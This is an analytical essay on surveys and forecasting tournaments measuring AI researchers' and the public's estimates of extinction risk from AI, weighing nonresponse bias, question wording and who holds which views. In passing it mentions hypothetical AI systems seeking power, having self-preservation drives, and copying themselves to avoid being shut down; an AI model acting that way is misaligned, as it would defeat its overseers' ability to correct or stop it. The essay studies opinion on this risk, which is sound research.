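AI Impacts has checked the 2023 round of its survey more thoroughly than any other. It looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues, found about 20,000 email addresses, and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risks. Of the people whose addresses worked, 15% took part.

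People could still have quit after seeing the questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They saw at most the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. It is therefore unlikely that many sceptics dropped out because they objected to the questions.

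AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The top answer, that the topic had been a particular interest of theirs, was chosen by 10.3%. Almost anyone in the safety community would choose that answer, so the community makes up roughly a tenth of the sample at most.

On the general question about outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The safety community can't have produced these answers by itself. Even if all of the 10.3% were in the more worried group each time, 53% of the remaining researchers would still have given at least 5%, and 31% at least 10%.

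In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers critics of the survey with a stricter check. She looked only at people who had given superhuman machines little or very little thought, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median on the direct extinction question was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought so little about these machines are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on the survey because they were worried about them.

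This is good evidence against the strict version of the one-community view. It is weaker evidence that the risk is real, because it relies on the people who have thought least about the question. A researcher who has never considered the matter and has to give a number may choose 5% to mean "probably not, but who knows". Some may also have heard the figure before, since newspapers had reported earlier rounds of the survey and the invitation linked to past results. That can't explain the 5% in 2016, when there had been no earlier round.

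Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey and put it to the self-selected audience at the Harvard talk. Before the talk, the audience's average estimate was about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because the wording had changed a little and more than two years had passed. Still, if most of the survey's respondents had been enthusiasts for the subject, their answers would probably have been much closer to those of the Harvard audience, or at least to the 25% median among leaders at the existential-risk summit.

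### Which researchers give higher estimates

Grace and colleagues compared groups within the 2023 sample. The table gives each group's median answer to the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment.

| Group of researchers | Median |
|---|---|
| Had thought little or very little about the subject | 5% |
| Had thought about it a lot or a great deal | 9% |
| Worked in universities | 5% |
| Worked in industry | 5% |
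| First degree in North America | 5% |
| First degree in Europe | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% |

Researchers who had thought most about the subject gave higher estimates of the risk, 9% compared with 5% among those who had hardly considered it. This fits Paul Graham's claim that understanding produces concern, if understanding means knowing the arguments. It fits self-selection equally well, as Grace and colleagues point out. The difference is modest, and 9% is still well below the figures common inside the safety community.

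One table in the same paper shows a much larger gap, but it is unreliable. It reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. The next table puts the median answer to that question at 5% for people who had thought more, when it would have to be above 10% if the 71% were correct. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 38%, since it would leave almost nobody worried among people who had thought a moderate amount. The row for extremely good outcomes has the same kind of conflict, so the error probably affects the whole table.

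The median did not differ visibly by employer. This counts slightly against the idea that people in industry worry more because they see better models, though most industry researchers who publish at conferences don't work with unreleased frontier models. It also counts against the idea that companies' staff play down the danger because of their salaries.

Women generally gave lower probabilities to extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up only about one in ten of the researchers, so their answers have little effect on the total. The most experienced researchers were somewhat less worried. Overall, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least twenty years in their current field.

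Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia gave a median estimate twice as high as those who took theirs in North America or Europe. This is the opposite of what we would expect if worry had spread outwards from the communities described earlier, which grew up in California and Oxford and wrote mainly in English. The researchers educated in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task about 11 years sooner than other respondents did. This may partly explain their higher estimate, since a danger that seems close is easier to believe in.

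Many people who took their first degree in Beijing or Delhi have since moved to American universities and companies, so grouping researchers by first degree doesn't group them by where they work. Because answers cluster at 5% and 10%, a doubled median can again reflect a fairly small shift. On the general question about outcomes, the median was 5% in Asia and everywhere else. The safest conclusion is that researchers educated far from where the safety community is based are at least as worried as the rest.

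### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, published by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, seems to contradict all this. When asked in an open question what concerned them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports.

The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity one day, and be almost certain that faked video will damage the next election in her country. She would give 10% as her p(doom), but might well name faked video as her biggest worry. She would then count as one of the alarmed half in the AI Impacts survey and one of the unalarmed 97% in the other.

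The AI Impacts surveys show the same pattern. In 2024, researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these researchers, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Fewer said so of powerful AI systems with badly set goals (46%) or of such a system causing a catastrophe (43%). If asked an open question with room for only one answer, researchers would name the first two far more often than the last two, even though more than four in ten of them think a catastrophe deserves serious concern.

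Researchers can also hold a p(doom) of 5% or more while thinking that other people's fears are confused. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven per cent said almost entirely and another 44% said to a large extent, so a small majority thought misunderstanding was the main source of the worry. This suggests that many AI researchers don't think concern comes from understanding AI. They may have been thinking of the general public rather than the safety community, because the question didn't specify.

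AI researchers were also doubtful that AI systems would seek power, an important step in the argument for extinction. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. In Field's survey, about half of the experts expected AI systems to have drives for self-preservation, so opinion on these questions is split.

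Other answers suggest that researchers take the subject seriously as a technical problem but don't treat it as urgent. In Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, an advanced AI gives people what they asked for and not what they wanted. In 2023, 54% said this was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The share who want society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. AI Impacts includes making models easier to interpret in its definition of such research, so people can support it for reasons unrelated to extinction.

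O'Donovan's survey also has a serious weakness, as only 4% of the people invited replied. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, adds that the team chose whom to survey in a way that outsiders can't check, apparently didn't try to measure nonresponse bias, and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts later dropped 23% of the replies to its own 2024 round, though for an obvious reason, since those people should never have been invited.

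The response rate was 4%, so the true figure could easily be double or triple the reported 3%. But even at 9%, more than nine in ten researchers would put something else first. The one-community view is strongest here, because many AI researchers assign a moderate probability to catastrophe, but few outside the network that has built careers around that risk think it matters more than anything else about AI.

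### Two newer surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a different method, and its results look much more alarming. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries rated 24 risks over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, they judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical precautions in place, five risks remained above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment as well as dangerous AI capabilities.

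The definition of catastrophe explains much of this, and it means that none of these figures is a p(doom). An event counts if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. They aren't independent, because one large cyberattack could count under several headings, but the calculation shows how easily the definition could be met.

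A Delphi panel can't show how common a view is, either. Organisers select its members for their expertise, and people who agree to spend three rounds rating AI risks probably think those risks deserve attention. If members see one another's answers, some of their final agreement comes from the method. The study is most useful for showing which dangers a panel of specialists would deal with first.

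The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, after a summer of incidents and resignations. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and 34% preferred a slower pace, 29% the current one and 34% a faster one. The slower share was nearly the same as in 2023, although support for much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%. A move from about a third to more than half would be a big change. But Cybernews surveyed only 103 people, so the margin of error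 would be about ten points either way even with a random sample, and researchers who are upset about the news are more likely to answer a journalist's survey about it. The two surveys also asked different questions. People can want slower development because of jobs, cyberattacks or concentrated power, so their answers don't show how likely they think extinction is.

### What critics of the AI Impacts surveys say

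The most obvious complaint about the AI Impacts surveys is their low response rate. Of the researchers contacted, 15% took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. That is true, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on a forum for effective altruists, Paul Christiano asked the better question of how large the bias could plausibly be. How much the bias matters depends on the finding. A modest difference in response rates could change the exact median. On the general question about outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance. If those people were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median among all the researchers would be below 5%.

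The finding that a sizeable minority is worried is much sturdier. If researchers who gave at least 10% were five times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about 11% of the field instead of 38%. But that would require more than half of all worried researchers, and only about one in ten of the rest, to have replied to an invitation that didn't mention risk. If the worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, which seems more plausible, the true share would be about 24%.

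Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These differences should not have raised the estimate much. Industry and academia had the same median, seniority made only a small difference, and the shortage of people from Asia would, if anything, have made the estimate too low.

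This comparison can't detect people who didn't respond because of their opinions. AI Impacts knows of a few cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be around 10% of non-respondents. Suppose that figure is right, all of them would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 58% to about 53%. On related questions, there could also be bias in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

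Critics also object to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both major funders of AI safety, paid for it, and the paper's acknowledgements thank William MacAskill, Jaan Tallinn and many others from the community. AI Impacts says it has never had trouble finding money for this work, so it has little reason to please anyone. It adds that spending about $100,000 to reduce bias, mostly on payments to respondents, would be strange if it intended to introduce bias elsewhere.

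That is a fair reply to an accusation of cheating, but a weaker one to a charge of unintentional bias, which can come from the choice of questions. A team less interested in extinction might not have asked four versions of a question about it. But the choice of questions can't explain the answers. Grace and her colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so readers can check the results without trusting the team.

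Surveys by other teams could provide a better check on the AI Impacts results, but the picture is mixed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that used the same general question about outcomes and found a median estimate of 2% for extremely bad results. About 20% of those invited took part, a higher response rate than in any AI Impacts survey since. This suggests that the AI Impacts figure of 5% may be somewhat high, although two members of the 2019 team had also worked on the 2016 AI Impacts survey, so it wasn't really an outside check. In 2022 a separate group surveyed people who publish on computational linguistics, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target population responded, and people may call an outcome plausible even if they think its probability is small.

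In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up. Optimists can also believe there is a serious risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 48% of respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The last complaint, and I think the hardest to answer, is that the estimates depend on wording. In 2023, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better than people by 2047 and of being able to do every *job* by 2116, a gap of 69 years between nearly the same achievements.

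Researchers' answers about extinction were also inconsistent, though less so. One random group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment in any way. Another estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But 51% of the second group gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of the first.

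AI Impacts replies that every version produced a median of 5% or 10%, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. But every version asked people to supply a percentage, which may raise their answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. When the question included examples of very unlikely events with their odds, the estimates were nearly a million times lower. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers might shift less because they are more used to numbers. The suggestion is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on AI researchers.

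Grace calls the forecasts rough guesses, and AI Impacts doesn't claim that they are accurate. Grace says they are useful because they refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. They do refute it, but a policymaker can't use them to determine whether the risk is 5% or 0.05%.

### What would settle the point

Sending more invitations wouldn't help much, since a survey of 40,000 people with a 10% response rate would have the same nonresponse problem. A reader in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed inviting fewer people, about 4,000 researchers chosen at random, and paying them more, perhaps $100 each. If half of them replied, the payments would come to $200,000, roughly twice what AI Impacts mentions spending. A cheaper option would be to follow up by phone with 300 people who had ignored an earlier invitation and ask them a single question. If their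 answers matched those of the original respondents, that would mostly settle whether nonresponse had skewed the results.

The survey should also ask researchers directly about their ties to the safety community, because how much they have thought about AI's social impacts is only a proxy for belonging to it. It could ask whether they read LessWrong, have attended an effective altruism event, have taken money from a safety funder or have close friends who work on AI safety. Analysts could then examine the views of researchers with none of these ties. It would also help to ask those researchers where they first came across the idea of AI risk, because people can pick up a community's belief from a newspaper without meeting a member.

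To test the effect of wording, half of the respondents could see examples of very small odds before answering. Everyone could answer O'Donovan's open question about their main worry first, then the probability question, so that both answers came from the same people. An organisation with no stake in the dispute should run the survey, ideally with a known sceptic and a known worrier agreeing on the questions in advance.

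## Whether education, ability or forecasting skill predicts concern

Imagine a community of 500 very able people, 80% of whom are worried that AI will wipe out humanity. Outside it are 10,000 equally able people and 90,000 others, and only 5% of each of those groups are worried.

| Group | People | Worried | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, in the community | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Able, outside it | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
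| All able people | 10,500 | 900 | 8.6% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 4,500 | 5% |

Among able people, 8.6% are worried, compared with 5% of the rest. The whole difference comes from the 500 able people in the community, who make up less than one in twenty of all able people. Outside the community, able people are no more likely to be worried than anyone else. A pollster who doesn't know about the community may well conclude that cleverer people in general fear AI more.

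This is a composition effect. The pollster could detect it by asking people whether they belong to the community, then comparing able outsiders with other outsiders. In this example, the figure is 5% for both groups.

Even that comparison can mislead. Suppose no community existed at first, and 900 of the 10,500 able people worked out for themselves that AI was dangerous. Four hundred of them then found each other online and brought along 100 able friends who weren't worried. The table would look the same, but ability would have made people worry, and leaving out the community would hide that effect. To tell the two histories apart, the pollster would need to know what members believed before they joined.

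Effective altruists can easily shift the average of a few dozen experts, but they are too few to noticeably change a national poll's figure for graduates. The United States has tens of millions of university graduates, while only 2,078 people worldwide answered the 2024 survey of effective altruists.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on forecasting skill comes from a contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages.

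Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the institute paid people for other things, such as writing arguments that persuaded other participants and forecasting smaller events that might come first. It also used reciprocal scoring, in which people earn more if they correctly guess what the other participants will forecast.

Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute's staff, gives these median estimates.

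| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The superforecasters, who had the best record of predicting ordinary events, thought extinction by 2100 about one-eighth as likely as the AI experts did. The experts' median estimate of 3% is close to the 5% typical in surveys of AI researchers, though only about 30 experts answered. Both groups' medians were far below the 25% median among leaders at the existential-risk summit.

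The superforecasters still thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. Voters in The Argument's poll did nearly the reverse, though the superforecasters had an easier choice because they were comparing AI only with other catastrophes.

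Some of the gap between the groups may come from how people turn opinions into numbers. A superforecaster who thinks extinction is a remote possibility is comfortable writing 0.1%, while someone with the same opinion who is less used to small probabilities may write 5%.

### Who the experts were

Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that, according to the full results, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the opening example, a community that made up less than 5% of the able group still produced a misleading gap, so a 42% share could matter a great deal.

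In the most extreme case, every expert who had been to a meetup would have given a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, and only about one in seven of those who hadn't would be as worried as the median expert. The real effect is surely smaller, because going to one meetup doesn't make anyone a believer. The 42% attendance figure also covers experts on every subject, so the share among AI experts could be higher or lower. A fairer test of forecasting skill would compare experts and superforecasters who had never been to a meetup.

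One reader suspected a subtler selection effect, in which the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to odd ideas, including AI risk. The reader considered months of debate with strangers about the end of the world normal for a superforecaster but unusual for a professor. By this reader's account, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The reader proposed giving everyone a personality test, which would be cheap and quite informative.

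It is also unclear how much the AI experts knew about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who said he noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise. But he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, and the institute says its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. The sample also included think-tank generalists, so "AI expert" covered people with very different kinds of knowledge.

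The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear war. According to one reader's comment, experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. That gap is much smaller in percentage points than the one on AI, but the ratio is nearly the same. The experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and eight times for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks.

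If the experts feared AI because of something they understood about it, there would be no reason to expect a similar ratio between their estimates and the superforecasters' for nuclear war. Perhaps specialists in any danger come to think it is larger than other people do, or chose their field because they already thought so. Superforecasters may also give lower figures for anything that has never happened. Alexander points out that the two groups mostly agreed on risks with a long record, such as ordinary pandemics and global warming, and disagreed about events without precedent.

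### Why the debate changed so few minds

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when they were less likely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. That risk is lower for a forecast about 2100 than for one about next year, because the forecaster will probably be dead before it can be checked.

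As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and that they overestimated how worried other participants would be.

The second finding is consistent with people spending their time among others who share their fears. The first is weaker evidence, because an honest worrier would also combine extreme long-range forecasts with ordinary short-range ones. Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable in 2060 has no reason to make strange forecasts about 2024.

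Participants who were better at guessing other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the AI experts, the fifth who did best at this put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This measure, called reciprocal scoring, has predicted accuracy on short-range questions, so the better forecasters may be less worried. But the top fifth was five people, and the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

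Another difficulty with the method is that people tend to assume others think roughly as they do. When most of the participants they have to guess about give low estimates, a person with a low estimate will score well just by making that assumption, and a person with a high one will score badly. The link between low estimates and good scores would then reflect who took part.

Several participants blamed the format. One had never changed their mind through slow comment threads and wanted video calls. Another often waited more than a week for a reply, had forgotten the details by then, and never felt connected to a team of mostly anonymous usernames. McCluskey complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions. He also found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

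Alexander thinks many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that two months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. He still found the result uncomfortable. He lowered his own estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which he said was the lowest he could intuitively accept.

Another complaint is that the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from AI rose from 6% to 15% over roughly the following year. But when the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, most didn't want to change their answers.

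Disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

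### Eight weeks of structured argument

The institute's next study addressed the complaint about shallow discussion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of them had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants came mainly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and from the wider effective altruism community.

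The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

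They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who only corrected a typing error.

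This result counts against Paul Graham's claim that understanding AI makes people fear it. The sceptics were able people who spent two working weeks on the subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet their views barely changed. The result counts equally against the idea that the worried side has never heard good objections.

The way participants were selected limits both conclusions. The sceptics had already spent four months in the tournament without being persuaded, so anyone the arguments had won over by then was not eligible. Because the study recruited people who disagreed, it can't show how able people with no opinion would respond. A stronger test would give such people the same 80 hours.

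### What the two sides disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates of the risk. The method multiplies how much an answer would change someone's estimate by how likely that answer is, so a shocking but very unlikely event gets little weight.

Even a fairly good crux had only a modest effect. In one worked example, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain alarming discovery has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37% if the discovery happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. Either way, the estimate remains far below the worried group's.

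One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Theoretical arguments generally didn't move the sceptics, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations. The worried participants cared more about progress in making AI do what people intend.

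The two sides' longer-term forecasts were surprisingly close. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The sceptics put it at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

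Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and thought people would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than them. Neither starting point depends on a fact about AI that the other group didn't know, or suggests low ability.

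"Sceptic" is also a slightly misleading name. One of them remarked, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be conformity, as a tribal explanation predicts. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and participants might not know which one applies to them.

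### Did either camp forecast better?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The worried participants were not much better or worse at predicting them, so these results give us little reason to trust or distrust their longer-term forecasts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue.

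Accuracy did not predict concern either. The correlations between participants' accuracy in forecasting the next three years and their estimates of various long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero.

Nearly everyone in this group was a good forecaster, so a link between forecasting skill and concern could exist in the wider population without showing up here. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball players score most, though it strongly affects who becomes a professional. Estimates from the public don't help to fill the gap, because they vary so much with the wording of the question.

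The two groups differed more clearly on the AI questions. Both underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
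| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. So the group that was more worried about AI was also less wrong about how fast it would improve. This counts in the experts' favour, but all four results came out on the fast side, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one would be. Anyone who assumed rapid progress would have done well on all of them.

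On two climate questions, however, the experts were further off than the superforecasters, though both groups expected clean technology to advance much faster than it did. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also more optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They seem to have expected technology in their own fields to move quickly, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

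The superforecasters' mistakes matter most for those who doubted the danger because they thought AI was mostly hype. These people should now be more worried than they were in 2022. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate rose to 1% when they assumed powerful AI, so being wrong about the pace of progress wouldn't by itself bring them near 20%.

Some other forecasters with good records are more worried. A reader of the institute's 2023 announcement pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done well in recent contests and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that these were very few examples and that ties to the same community might explain the higher estimates.

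More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Education and everyday concern about AI

Polls of the public measure education far more often than ability. Most of their questions are about general concern, which seems somewhat higher among better-educated Americans.

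In 2026 Anthropic surveyed Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, 64% were worried that AI would cost people their jobs, and more educated people worried more. LeoDex attributes this to AI's growing ability to do the tasks that educated people are paid for. If that is right, an accountant may worry more than a roofer because her job is more exposed, even if she has never thought about superintelligence.

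Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, found that 46% of people with a college degree expected AI to do more good than harm to people's day-to-day work, compared with 21% of those with a high-school education or less. But graduates were more likely than less-educated people to expect harm when asked about privacy, elections, inequality and civility. Their optimism about work doesn't contradict the Anthropic result, because a translator can be glad that AI drafts her letters and still expect it to take her job.

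A third poll, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,067 likely voters how concerned they were about AI. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, helped run it.

| Education | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school diploma | 33% | 32% | 65% |
| Some college | 31% | 44% | 75% |
| College degree | 31% | 45% | 76% |
| Graduate degree | 32% | 42% | 74% |

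When the two answers are combined, people who have been to college are about ten points more likely to be concerned, but the share who are very concerned is almost identical at every level of education. College seems to go with mild concern in place of no concern, and a graduate degree adds no more. Since people who fear extinction would presumably call themselves very concerned, this poll gives no sign that education makes that fear more common.

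It can't rule it out either, because "very concerned" includes people who are furious about deepfakes, and a small group who feared extinction could be hidden among them. Graduates are also richer than other voters and do different work, so even the ten-point gap may have little to do with what they learned.

### Harvard undergraduates and American voters

In one comparison that deals directly with extinction, however, Harvard undergraduates expressed less concern than American voters did. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that, in two later surveys using the same wording, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

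A gap of 30 points is much too large to be sampling error, but the two surveys can't support the conclusion that highly educated people are less worried about extinction. Such a finding would count against both the view that this is an elite fear and the view that being clever leads people to it.

They took place at different times. The poll of voters came two months after the statement made headlines around the world. Concern about AI ending the human race fell ten points in YouGov's polling between April 2023 and late 2024. A similar fall in agreement with the statement would account for about a third of the gap.

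The samples differ in more than education. Harvard undergraduates are mostly between 18 and 22, unusually good at exams, often from wealthy families and still working towards their degrees. A 19-year-old at Harvard and a 60-year-old with a doctorate both count as highly educated, but there is no reason to expect them to agree about AI. The students' own association ran the Harvard survey, and only a small fraction of undergraduates answered it.

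Some people agree with almost any serious-sounding sentence a pollster shows them, as the contradictory answers in the Yahoo News survey suggested. If Harvard students do this less than other people, they will agree less with the statement about extinction, whatever they think of the danger. Many of the superforecasters could also have signed the statement without contradicting themselves, although they put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1%.

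A fair comparison would use a single poll and compare voters with degrees to voters of similar age without them. A pollster who had asked about education could do this without new interviews.

### What a direct test would need

Education is only a rough guide to ability. Many able people never went to university, and a degree also changes someone's job, friends and choice of newspaper. Professional success isn't a much better measure, but the most-cited AI researchers were about as worried as the rest of their field.

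A direct test would start by measuring reasoning in a random sample of adults. Psychologists often use the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but those who check find that it costs 5. The study would also need to test numeracy, because someone can be thoughtful and still bad at probability.

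Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by a fixed date. People who struggle with probabilities often say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. If less numerate people do this more often, they will appear more frightened of AI, and ability will seem to reduce concern when it has only made people less likely to say "50%" for "I don't know". Offering a "don't know" option would help.

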